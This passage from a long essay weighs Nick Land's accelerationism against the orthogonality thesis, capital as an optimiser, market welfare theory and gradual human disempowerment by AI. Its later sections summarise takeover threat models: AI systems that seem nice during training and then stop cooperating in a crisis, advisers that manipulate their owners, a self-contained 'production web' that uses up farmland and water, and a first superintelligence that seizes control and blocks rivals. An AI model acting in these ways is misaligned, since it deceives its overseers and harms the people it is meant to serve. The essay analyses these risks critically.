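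Gandhi also has more options than taking the pill or refusing it, though Land calls the choice Boolean. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to disturb his values. He could first study what it means for a value to improve rather than merely change, or how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad. Such study might itself change his values, as the philosopher Peter Singer's reasoning led him to reject much of ordinary morality. But other people think hard about the foundations of ethics and decide to keep the values they have.

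Land answers this caution by saying that nobody can consider whether to obey the will-to-think "without already deciding". He is partly right, since anyone who weighs the question is relying on thought. But using thought to weigh the question doesn't commit a person to obeying the will-to-think. Gandhi can value thinking enough to consider the pill carefully and still decide that the risk is too high. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemical reply to Land, charges that a position can immunise itself against reasons. The charge fits this part of Land's argument, because he counts every objection as agreement.

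He also argues that if Gandhi spends ten years looking for a safer pill while a less scrupulous rival takes this one today, the rival may be running the country by the time Gandhi is ready. This is a serious point, but it makes the pill look much less attractive. Each person would take it for fear of the others, and all of them might lose values that none of them wanted to give up. This is a multipolar trap, like the one that led the fish farmers to switch off their filters. It is a reason to seek an agreement about the pill, but it doesn't show that taking the pill is good.

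### Taylor's middle position

Land is right that thinking changes what people want, and many of his critics would agree. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor takes up this point in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She credits Land with inspiring many of her ideas but rejects both his conclusion and Bostrom's.

Taylor's main target is the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from the weak form. The weak form, like Bostrom's thesis, is only about which minds are possible. The strong form, as Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* puts it, says that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty beyond the difficulty of pursuing the goal itself. Taylor takes this to imply that

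length of the agent's program ≈ length of the part for intelligence + length of the part for the goal + a constant.

She doubts that the lengths can simply be added together, since a goal can reuse parts of the intelligence. A machine that already reasons about mathematical proofs would need few extra lines to make proofs its goal. Making paperclips its goal would require adding a description of a paperclip. Some combinations of mind and goal are therefore simpler than others, and probably more likely.

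Land's view would be what Taylor calls the Diagonality Thesis, which says that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She argues that both this thesis and strong orthogonality are false. In her view, values tend to change as a mind becomes more intelligent, but different minds need not end up with the same ones. On a graph of goals against intelligence, the path would be oblique.

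One of her arguments is that intelligent agents should tend to have more consistent preferences than simple ones. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader could keep swapping drinks with him until he had no pennies left. A highly intelligent agent would probably notice and fix the inconsistency, but a simple agent might not be able to, because perfect consistency in a complicated world takes an impossible amount of computation. The argument implies a correlation between intelligence and values, but it doesn't establish which things intelligent agents would consistently prefer.

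Another argument is that an agent's beliefs cannot be separated from its values by observing its behaviour alone. Suppose Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Anna thinks the chance of rain is 1/2. She values the umbrella at 4 if it rains and at −2 if it stays dry, because it is a nuisance to carry. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, but he cares only half as much about what happens in the rain.

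| | Chance of rain | Value in rain | Value if dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1/2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Ben | 2/3 | 2 | −2 | 2/3 |

Ben's expected value is two-thirds of Anna's. The same ratio would hold for anything else they might do about the weather, so they will always make the same choices. In general, one can double the weight an agent gives to some set of possible worlds, halve how much it cares about what happens in them, and leave its behaviour unchanged. Taylor argues that intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so if we can exchange beliefs for values in this way, it is hard to be sure that intelligence doesn't affect values too. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, because a defender of orthogonality could say that some beliefs are also unaffected by thinking.

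Her answer draws on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which more and more programs trade on which statements are true. Some statements are undecidable, meaning they can never be proved or disproved, and their probabilities can settle at different values depending on how the market starts. This counts against Land, because even unlimited thinking does not lead every such market to the same conclusion. But these probabilities also shift along the way to fit the others, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, so it is hard to identify a part of the system that thinking will never change.

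Taylor argues that a machine's goal may no longer determine what it should do once its theory of the world changes. If eighteenth-century chemists had built a machine to stop wood from losing phlogiston, the substance they thought escaped from burning things, the machine would eventually have learned that there is no phlogiston. It could then start preventing fires, keep oxygen away from wood, or decide that it has nothing left to do, and its original goal would not settle which. A superintelligence might face the same problem with paperclips or human happiness if its physics turned out to be very different from ours.

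Current machines mix knowledge with goals to some extent. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) compares agents that plan every step from a model of the world with agents that have learned a policy for one task. Full planning is flexible, because an agent can use the same model for a new goal, but it requires so much computation that builders often settle for a learned policy, which is quick but not much use for other tasks. This supports Taylor more than Land, since a learned policy ties the agent's knowledge to one task and does not make the agent seek more knowledge.

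Defenders of orthogonality can answer some of these objections. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* claims that the thesis fails because some goals do not fit into simple models of the world. But the strong form already makes an exception for goals that are hard to compute, as a reply to that post points out, and Bostrom made one for very simple minds. Taylor's arguments also leave the weak form mostly intact, because she has not shown that a superintelligence that wants paperclips is impossible, though it may be awkward to build or need to revise its idea of a paperclip.

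How much Taylor and Land differ in practice depends on how oblique the path is. She guesses that it is only about three degrees from Land's diagonal, though she isn't sure what question this answers. She compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current, where the crew has to allow for the current but can still choose a course. Wei Dai, commenting on Taylor's post, replies that aligning machines matters as much as ever so long as superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values are ours. He thinks her view is, in practice, much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Land's. That seems right, because a small change in direction can make a large difference over a long time, and people have a reason to influence the future if they have any choice about where it leads.

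### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, revives Land's claim in a more careful form. It accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not make a machine moral. It disputes only whether training, self-improvement and competition are likely to produce such a maximiser. It argues that machines which value intelligence, keep their options open and learn more about the world will tend to beat machines that do not, so the long-run winner will want intelligence for its own sake.

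The main reason is that keeping a petty goal is a burden. A paperclip maximiser would have to hold on to its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, refuse improvements that might weaken its attachment to paperclips, and defend itself against rivals with no such burden. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument, comparing giving a machine a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but eventually something will knock it over, and it will not right itself.

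One objection is that the paperclip maximiser could put all its resources into research and computers until it had beaten its rivals, and make paperclips afterwards. The 2026 essay grants that a machine can pursue intelligence as a means, but it answers that competition also tests whether the machine's motives survive as it changes. So the argument depends on how much of a disadvantage it is merely to keep a goal that one is not yet acting on.

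A simple model gives a rough idea of how large this disadvantage would have to be. Suppose two machines start out equal and grow by reinvesting what they have. One has intelligence as its only goal. The other has the goal of making paperclips, and storing and protecting that goal reduces its growth rate by a fixed share.

| Share of growth rate lost | Doublings before the rival is twice as large |
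|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |

If pursuing paperclips slowed a machine's growth by 10 per cent, a rival without that goal would soon have a decisive lead. But a machine that began with one kilogram of matter would need fewer than 180 doublings to equal all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10^53 kilograms. If the goal slowed growth by only 0.1 per cent, the rival would be about 13 per cent larger when the matter ran out. A small advantage might decide a war between two such machines, and the true loss might be much higher than 0.1 per cent. It might also be very small, since a machine might keep its goal in a short file and consult it occasionally. The argument needs an estimate of the loss, and nobody has one.

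Competition may not favour intelligence as strongly as the argument assumes, either. Thinking takes energy and time, so selection favours intelligence only as far as its benefits outweigh those demands. Most living things have managed with little intelligence, so selection probably doesn't always lead to more of it. Bacteria have been competing for billions of years and still outweigh people many times over. In a race to spread through space, the winners might be simple probes that copy themselves quickly and consume whatever they find. Supporters of Land's view can reply that people, the most intelligent animals on Earth, dominate it in a way that ants do not, and that intelligent competitors with good strategy might defeat any number of simple probes. Both arguments have merit, which suggests that the outcome depends on the environment.

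The 2026 essay also uses human history as evidence. An alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider would hardly guess that its builders descended from animals that competed for food and mates. In the essay's account, their old desires for status and exploration broadened once they had general intelligence. This is good evidence that goals can broaden, but weaker evidence that they broaden towards intelligence. The world spends only a few per cent of its income on research, and much of that research is for developing better medicines, cars and telephones. People also still devote a lot of effort to older desires, such as food. Goals can spread in other directions too. This seems to have happened when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it became hostile to people rather than more curious.

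Even if all these difficulties had answers, the argument would apply only where there are competitors. Defenders of orthogonality can agree that competition makes some goals more likely to emerge than others. They claim that somebody could build a mind to pursue almost any goal if nothing else were competing with it. Showing which minds win competitions cannot refute that claim, just as the rarity of white rabbits in a forest full of foxes does not show that white rabbits would be hard to breed.

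This gap matters because the first superintelligence might have no competitors. If it improved quickly enough, it could take control while it still had the goal that training gave it, and then prevent any rival from appearing. The 2026 essay calls this possibility the real crux, and answers that a ruler of the world would still need its intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats. But this shows only that the ruler would have a use for intelligence. A paperclip maximiser in sole control would maintain its intelligence in order to make paperclips, and no rival would exist to punish it for pursuing that goal. Selection might begin again if its parts or descendants drifted away from its goal and fought each other. Whether they would depends on how well it could copy its goals and police its parts, and Land's general claims about intelligence do not settle that.

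The essay names some results that would count against its claim. For example, capable models might keep their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changed, or machines with narrow goals might regularly beat those that sought intelligence. These are sensible tests, but today's models can provide only indirect evidence, because the essay is about machines that rewrite themselves and compete over very long periods, and no one has observed such machines.

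### What a victory for intelligence would mean for people

If Land is right that every sufficiently advanced machine ends up wanting more intelligence, people would have no reason to expect good treatment from such a machine, since it would compete with them for energy and materials. It might find them useful for a while, as a source of electricity or data, but it would have no other reason to care whether they were fed. In "Pythia Unbound", Land sides with an oracle, a machine that people confine to answering questions. Bostrom worried that somebody might think such a machine safe to build, as Ross Andersen explains in an essay quoted in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*

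*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* readily admits that a real superintelligence might be utterly indifferent to our survival. It argues that a universe without people need not be worthless, since other minds could produce understanding and beauty of their own. But selection for intelligence doesn't guarantee that they would. A machine could design better and better versions of itself forever without enjoying anything or making anything beautiful. Anyone who calls that future good must think that intelligence is valuable even when nobody benefits from it. Few people seem to want such a future now, and there is little reason to think that more would want it on reflection.

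Land's claim is worse news for people than Bostrom's. Bostrom's claim allows for a superintelligence that cares about people, so developers can try to build one. But if Land is right, such a machine would eventually stop caring about people, however carefully it was built. Alexander's way out of the multipolar traps, which relies on a friendly AI, would therefore be temporary.

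## Capital as an optimiser, and how far it serves people today

The competition that Land expects among machines already takes place among firms. Firms competed long before computers existed, so we can examine what their competition has produced and how much of it people wanted. In this section, we say that capital serves people to the extent that it gives them what they want now, whether or not they would want it on reflection.

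### Selection by profit

Suppose two bakeries of the same size open in a town. One owner pays her staff well above the going rate and earns 5 per cent a year on her capital. The other pays the going rate and earns 10 per cent. If both reinvest everything, the second bakery will be about four times as large as the first after thirty years, and about four in five of the town's bakers will work for the lower wage. This happens because the more profitable firm grows faster, even though neither owner intended the result.

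In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian showed how little the owners need to understand for profitable methods to spread. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Someone who knew which road had them could predict where the traffic would be later. Similarly, an economist can predict which
methods will spread by knowing which are profitable, without assuming that businesspeople are clever or greedy.

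Selection by profit has limits. A profitable firm does not grow if its owner spends the profits on a yacht, and a monopolist can run a firm badly for decades. Selection through growth alone is also slow. If firms earning 10 per cent a year started with 1 per cent of the market and their rivals earned 5 per cent, the more profitable firms would need almost a century to reach half of the market.

Most changes in business come faster because people copy what works. The blog Nintil, replying to Alexander's comparison of capitalism to evolution, argues that this makes capitalism a much better process. Firms can learn from each other and prepare for a shortage before it arrives, whereas natural selection works only on what has already happened. These differences are real, but they mostly make capital a faster optimiser. A baker who foresees that competition will favour low wages may cut pay sooner.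 Foresight helps the staff only if somebody uses it for a purpose other than profit, as people sometimes do.

### Land's thesis that capitalism is an artificial intelligence

Land goes much further than this in "Machinic Desire", "Meltdown" (1994) and "Teleoplexy" (2014), where he treats capital as an intelligence that is assembling itself out of human societies. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* (Tuomas, 2022) cites a 2017 interview in which Land called capitalism and artificial intelligence the same process. Parts of this claim are quite ordinary, even though it sounds mad.

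One ordinary part of the idea that capital is an optimiser is the loop of profit and reinvestment, which engineers call positive feedback. Another is that markets process information that no single person has. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. If intelligence just means finding means to ends, calling this intelligent is a stretch but not absurd.

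The loop can also change its own rules. Land writes in "Teleoplexy" that "Acceleration is techonomic time". Non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* explains the phrase by comparing capitalism to a game in which the players' moves alter the rules. For example, a company might use its profits to build a faster stock exchange, which would change how investors value that company and others.

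Land's distinctive claim is that this process has its own ends and that people are its materials. Tyler's *The Future Takes Care of Itself* describes this as the possibility that capitalism increasingly treats people as instruments of its own expansion. The idea is older than Land. Mackay and Avanessian's *#ACCELERATE#* traces it to Karl Marx, who wrote in the 1850s that the factory worker was becoming an organ of the machine, and to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which raises the question of whether people might only be pollinators for a civilisation of machines. In the 1970s, the French Marxist Jacques Camatte concluded that capital had become independent of human will. Unlike Land, who wanted the process to go faster, Camatte wanted people to abandon the world capital had made.

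If capital had ends of its own, we would expect it to keep growing even when its owners, workers and customers all wanted something else, and to find ways round obstacles. Tax avoidance seems to fit, since accountants soon find a new loophole when a government closes one. But their clients want to keep more of their money, and that ordinary human motive explains the behaviour just as well.

The way output is used suggests that capital does not optimise only for its own growth. Households consume more than half of what the world produces, and only about a quarter goes into investment. People spend a great deal on holidays, pets and retired parents, which do little for the growth of capital. A process that aimed only at its own growth would feed and house people just well enough to keep them working, and reinvest the rest.

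According to Tuomas, Land answers that capital's problem is that it is still too human. But that makes his thesis a forecast of what capital will become, not a description of what it is now. His politics suggests the same. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona reports Land's complaint that universities, the media and civil servants are obstructing the acceleration towards machines that surpass human intelligence, which they could do only if people had not yet lost control of it.

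In the mid-1990s, Land expected artificial intelligence to overtake biological intelligence within a few decades. That prediction looks much less eccentric now, but progress in AI is poor evidence for his thesis. Firms that expected to make money from such machines would build them whether or not capital has any ends of its own.

The part about an invasion from the future is metaphor, since causes do not come after their effects. It could sensibly mean at least two things. One is that the results of selection look planned by somebody who knew the outcome in advance. The other is that a fiction can help to make itself true, which Land's circle called hyperstition. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure, and a story about coming machine intelligence could attract the money to build it. Guariento (2017) classes "Meltdown" and "Machinic Desire" as hyperstitional texts, but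 sees a dead end here, because the power of such fictions conflicts with the idea that humanity is bound to become machine, since a future that was already settled would not need fiction to bring it about.

Two further criticisms concern what Land leaves out. Tuomas cites the climate crisis against Land's vision, and a loop of growth could indeed destroy the conditions it depends on before it reaches any goal. In *On Nick Land*, the media theorist Wark (2017) points out that Land never pursues the question of property. This matters because all capital belongs to somebody, who could spend it or give it away. Land could reply that owners who did so would be replaced by others who did not. That is a good reply, but it relies only on selection by profit, which can happen without an alien mind.

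### Corporations compared with a superintelligence

A more modest version of the idea is that individual corporations already behave like badly aligned machines. In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that when technology executives imagine a machine pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences, they are describing their own companies. In a talk the same year, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations very old, very slow AIs. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, had already argued that the risk of a robot takeover is very small, but that few people notice the artificial agents they already live with, such as corporations. He wanted society to define the rights and responsibilities of corporations and make sure they behave well.

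The comparison between corporations and superintelligence is right about scale, since no single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from the quality of thought, and from many minds working together. Corporations come closest to the last kind, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any present group of people.

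But many tasks can't be divided among people the way designing an airliner can. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could have found the best player on its staff, but a thousand weaker colleagues would hardly have improved that player's moves, and the world champion would have won. The chess champion Garry Kasparov likewise won a game against a team made up of the rest of the world. Strategy seems to be more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are often worse at it than their cleverest employee.

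A corporation also thinks no faster than its staff and can do little to improve their brains. Arbital notes that very few companies have even tried internal prediction markets, where employees bet on whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass confident managers. A superintelligent program might rewrite its own methods, run thousands of times faster than a person and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

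Companies do not pursue their goals very single-mindedly, either. A manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, while most of the benefit would go to shareholders. Tobacco companies have done terrible things for profit, but their directors would still object to a profitable plan that killed them. Other companies, governments and the public also push back, and they are about as clever as the company and think at the same speed.

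This reply works well against treating a corporation as an example of superintelligence, but it is weaker as a permanent description of corporations. In 2016 a company, Google's subsidiary DeepMind, did defeat one of the world's best Go players with its program AlphaGo. A corporation that hands its thinking to machines is no longer limited to human speed or human minds. It might also lose the employees who would have refused an order.

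The danger posed by corporations doesn't establish how dangerous superintelligences would be, or vice versa. Arbital rejects the argument that superintelligences must be harmless because corporations are. It also rejects the argument that corporations are the real danger, unless somebody has first shown that superintelligences are harmless or very unlikely. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that act without love or care for people, but also a great force for good because they compete to supply what people need. Economists have a precise account of when such competition works.

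### What a market maximises

The account starts from the first welfare theorem, under which free trade is efficient if certain conditions hold, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. There must be a market for everything people care about, buyers and sellers must be too small to influence prices, and buyers must know what they are getting. Business must not harm or benefit outsiders except through prices, and people must always want a bit more of something.

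To prove this, suppose that some other arrangement would make Clara better off and nobody worse off. Her new basket of goods must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least what they spend now, or they could have afforded something better. So the new baskets together cost more than everyone's combined income. But firms are already producing the most valuable output they can at these prices, and all of its value is paid out as income. The economy therefore cannot produce the new baskets.

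Efficiency is a weak standard, since an economy in which one person owns everything can meet it. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, meaning how well each person's wants are satisfied. Each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar.

To see why, write λ for a person's marginal utility of income. People spend their money so that the last unit of each good they buy gives them utility of λ times its price. A planner who wanted to maximise the weighted sum would share out each good until

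weight × utility of the last unit

was the same for everybody. If the weight is 1/λ, this product is 1/λ × λ × price, which is simply the price, and everyone faces the same price. So the planner would choose what the market has already done, provided that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before.

The weights depend on income. Utility is commonly assumed to be the logarithm of income, so doubling a person's income gives the same benefit whether they are rich or poor. The marginal utility of income is then one divided by income, and each person's weight equals their income. Someone with an income of 99 counts 99 times as much as someone with an income of 1.

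Suppose these two people are the only customers in an economy with 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of either wine or bread. The rich person wants only wine and the poor person only bread. The market will put 99 workers in the vineyards and one in the bakery. A planner who gave the two people equal weight would divide the workers evenly. Both results are efficient, because more bread always means less wine, but the difference matters to a poor person who is short of bread.

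If money lost its value faster as people got richer, the weights would be even more unequal. If marginal utility fell with the square of income, for example, the rich person would count 9,801 times as much. In every case the market treats all dollars alike, so a dollar that would have bought somebody's dinner counts for no more than one that buys a slightly better wine. The theorem does not imply that this is fair, and it is consistent with a government taxing the rich person and giving the money to the poor one, after which the market would maximise a different sum.

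Even with equal incomes, the market would serve only the wants that people bring to it. Alexander describes looking down on Las Vegas and thinking that no philosophy on Earth would endorse spending so much on casinos. Nintil answers that many visitors enjoy gambling and that it is hard to make a utilitarian case against the city. This is a fair account of what people want now, but Alexander's complaint is about what they would want on reflection, which the welfare theorem does not cover.

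### When the conditions fail

Alexander uses an Ethiopian coffee plantation to show how easily what is profitable can differ from what people want. The plantation competes with many others to sell beans to Americans. Then the growers discover a toxic pesticide that raises their yield.

Some invented figures show when this would matter. Suppose a bag of clean coffee costs $3 to produce, a bag of sprayed coffee costs $2.50, and competition keeps prices equal to costs. A drinker values a bag at $5 before counting any harm from the pesticide, which comes to $2 per sprayed bag.

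| Whom the pesticide harms | Buyer's expected gain from a clean bag | Buyer's expected gain from a sprayed bag | Which bag sells | True gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkers, who know about it | $2 | $0.50 | Clean | $2 |
| Drinkers, who do not know | $2 | $2.50 | Sprayed | $0.50 |
| Villagers downstream | $2 | $2.50 | Sprayed | $0.50 |

In the first case, greed is enough to keep the coffee clean, because a grower who sprayed would lose all his customers. In the second, greed leads growers to poison their customers, and a grower who refused to spray would go out of business. Labels would solve this problem if drinkers believed them. The third case is an externality, like the waste from the fish farms, so labels would help the villagers only if drinkers cared about them. A tax of more than 50 cents on each sprayed bag would make clean coffee cheaper again.

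Nintil expects such secrets to come out because a laboratory or a government would eventually find the pesticide. Customers could then sue, so a grower who thought far enough ahead would not use it. But this depends on how long the grower can go without the extra money. Suppose spraying earns an extra $10,000 a year for five years, after which the plantation permanently loses its usual profit of $30,000 a year. A patient owner would not spray, but one who would go bankrupt within the year without the extra $10,000 might. Intense competition puts more owners in that position. Nintil also concedes that Americans would struggle to sue poor farmers in another country, though it says rich countries deal with such problems easily.

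### Four restraints on the race to the bottom

Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not made life steadily worse: excess resources, physical limitations, utility maximisation and coordination. He uses the plantation mainly to illustrate the third, but it can illustrate all four.

Excess resources give people the freedom to do things that do not pay. Alexander compares the present age to a whale carcass sinking to the sea floor, where the first animals to find it feast until others arrive. A coffee plantation with good land and few rivals could keep a patch of forest or pay for a school and still make money. If new growers came in and the price of coffee fell, the owner might have to choose between the school and the business. This freedom lasts only as long as wealth grows faster than the number of competitors for it. Nintil points out that birth rates in rich countries have fallen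 below two children per woman, so for now the population shows no sign of growing until it uses up the surplus.

Physical limits prevent some kinds of cruelty by making them unprofitable. A coffee plantation owner who never let his pickers sleep would soon harvest very little. Alexander goes further, citing the historian John Moes's view that slavery in the American South was probably economically inefficient. Nintil disagrees, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel and what it takes to be the consensus of later research. If Fogel was right, physical limits allowed much worse cruelty than Alexander supposed. That would make the second restraint weaker, but it would also support Nintil's general case, because people would then have ended a profitable system partly because they thought it was wrong.

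The third restraint is the need to satisfy customers and workers. If the plantation's coffee gets too bad, Americans will stop buying it, and if its jobs get too unpleasant, nobody will take them. Alexander calls using competition in this way one of civilisation's greatest advances. But it protects workers only while employers need to attract them. If a baby boom left five people competing for every job, the plantation could cut wages and worsen conditions until it reached the physical limits.

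Nintil replies that a baby boom might instead lead to more plantations, with more reasonable conditions, and that even sweatshops usually pay more than the other jobs their workers could get. This is a good reason not to close a sweatshop, but it does not show that the workers are doing well, since the best job available can still be dangerous. Nintil accepts this and supports safety standards where contracts are not clear enough.

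Protecting anything that neither customers nor workers care about enough requires coordination. Alexander imagines that the plantation is on the habitat of a rare bird, or on the burial ground of a tribe that does not work there. Nintil answers that we have property and laws for this purpose. Alexander would agree, since he counts governments, unions, religions and even friendships among the institutions that keep people out of traps. But he worries that the people who run these institutions also compete. For example, a politician who wants to protect the bird may need campaign money from the coffee growers.

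Firms can coordinate with each other too. Nintil gives the example of PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com, whose staff were exhausting themselves competing for the same market until the companies merged in 2000. But such agreements are not always good for anyone else. Coffee growers who agreed to stop undercutting each other could afford to pay their pickers more, or they could keep the money and charge drinkers a higher price.

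Nintil's most useful criticism is that Alexander mixes up different problems. A sweatshop owner may want to pay his workers more but be unable to because of his rivals, or he may not care about his workers. Only the first case is a multipolar trap, and an agreement among owners would solve it. In the second, the owners are getting what they want, and somebody would have to force them to change. Similarly, Nintil says farm subsidies survive partly because the farmers who receive them are happy with them, not only because everybody is stuck with them.

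Nintil argues that if a race to the bottom forced countries to keep cutting taxes and rules to attract business, the whole world would look like Hong Kong by now. On its reading of the research, countries do not compete to allow more pollution, though some do seem to compete by loosening their labour laws. The history of life expectancy also favours the optimists. The global average was about 30 years in 1800 and is now above 70, and it rose most during the centuries in which capital grew fastest. Much of the gain came from public sewers and vaccination campaigns, which growing economies paid for.

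So competition has on the whole served people well for two centuries, though it has served those with money best. Alexander could accept this, because he claims that the restraints are fragile. He asks what would happen to the Ethiopian pickers if a robot could pick coffee better and more cheaply. Nintil suggests that they could find other work, or that drinkers who valued their jobs could buy "Fair Employment" coffee, picked by hand. That would keep the pickers employed only as long as enough drinkers were willing to pay the higher price, and the price gap would grow as the robots got cheaper.

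## What happens when the economy no longer needs people

If a robot could pick coffee more cheaply than people can, the Ethiopian pickers would lose their wages, and the plantation would lose its reason to treat them decently. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to society as a whole, arguing that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today mainly because they cannot run without them. AI could end this dependence even if no machine ever rebelled.

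Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want, so the standard is still present preferences. People sometimes keep a system aligned on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But much alignment arises without anyone intending it. An army that needs healthy recruits gives the government a reason to care about children's diets, and a supermarket needs customers who can afford groceries. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended alignment matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

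### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. So most of the money circulates, as firms pay people to make things and people spend their pay on what firms make. If AI did the work, the money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would make things for whoever had the money instead.

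This could happen without any firm wanting it. A firm that had people check every decision would be slower than rivals that didn't. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but few such taxes or rules apply to software. Expecting automation could also hasten it. If students think machines will soon read X-rays, fewer will train as radiologists, and the shortage will give hospitals another reason to buy the machines.

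Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome and a severe one. In the mild one, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Most of the economy ends up building and running computers for purposes unrelated to people. In the severe one, people cannot afford necessities. Suppose a family pays $2,000 a year to rent a hectare of farmland, and a data centre operator would pay $10,000 to cover it with solar panels. The family could double its income and still be outbid for the land. People might be short of food even while entertainment costs almost nothing.

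In their account of culture, ideas spread from person to person, and some help their hosts while others are parasitic. An idea that harms its hosts badly enough tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have hardly any. But if machines could create ideas, pass them on and act on them, an ideology could flourish while its human followers died out.

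Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Machines reproduce this pattern easily, but people spread it because they found it entertaining, so its selection still depended heavily on human taste.

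The argument about the state has more historical support. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make governments more responsive. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their people, and profits from AI might have the same effect or a worse one. An oil-rich dictator still depends on soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd, but a dictator with an automated army might not face that risk.

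A healthy part of society can sometimes correct the others, as when voters make governments regulate firms, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same kind of influence can serve bad purposes. The tobacco industry, for example, spent its profits for decades on shaping both the law and public opinion. A firm that had replaced its staff could likewise lobby against a tax on AI. The government would have some reason to listen, since the firm would now pay more tax than its former employees. Those employees might also get most of their news from AI systems that the firm's money helped to build.

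Corrections can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can buy food again. But they then depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their argument shows that one reason for serving people would weaken, but other reasons could remain. Families spend a great deal on dogs that do no work, and societies keep people with severe disabilities alive without expecting anything in return. As long as people who care about others control the machines, they can tell the machines to look after everybody. The argument leads to catastrophe only if these people lose control, stop caring, or find that caring puts them at too great a disadvantage.

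### How the owners might lose control

Two earlier accounts try to explain the loss of control. The first, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Machine learning makes it much easier to search for ways to improve a measure, so the gap between the measure and its intended goal could widen. In Christiano's story, investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but eventually their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

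Christiano also describes a more sudden danger, that training might produce some systems that want influence. These would be hard to detect, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, and tests for niceness would favour systems that are good at seeming nice. Such systems would behave well until society depended on so much automation that people could not recover from many machines failing at once. They might then stop cooperating, most likely during a war or some other disaster. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

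*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) puts more weight on competition. In its main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, because they can make deals faster than people can. They form a "production web" that mines, builds and manufactures without outside input. For years it sells people wonderful things at very low prices, so nobody can prove in court that it has done harm. Eventually it uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

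Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Aligning or shutting down a single company might therefore achieve as little as removing one polluter from the lake of fish farms.

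Competition explains why companies would produce and invest as much as possible, but not why they would never give the proceeds to their owners. If each company's machines aimed to benefit its shareholders, and the shareholders were running out of water, the machines should put as much effort into finding water as into building factories. It is hard to identify the decision at which the machines would stop serving the shareholders.

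Owners might give up control a little at a time. A board might tell its automated chief executive to stop asking for approval because rival companies had already done the same. If each step preserved 99 per cent of the owners' influence, they would have about 37 per cent left after a hundred steps. But this assumes that nobody ever restores what was lost, and a loyal machine would presumably warn the board. Critch, however, does not assume that the machines are loyal. He describes their real objectives as opaque networks of parameters that training tuned for productive business. His story is therefore closer to Christiano's than it first appears, since both depend on machines whose goals are at least slightly wrong. Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that society could drift away from human interests even if every machine followed its instructions.

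### Those who spend and those who only compete

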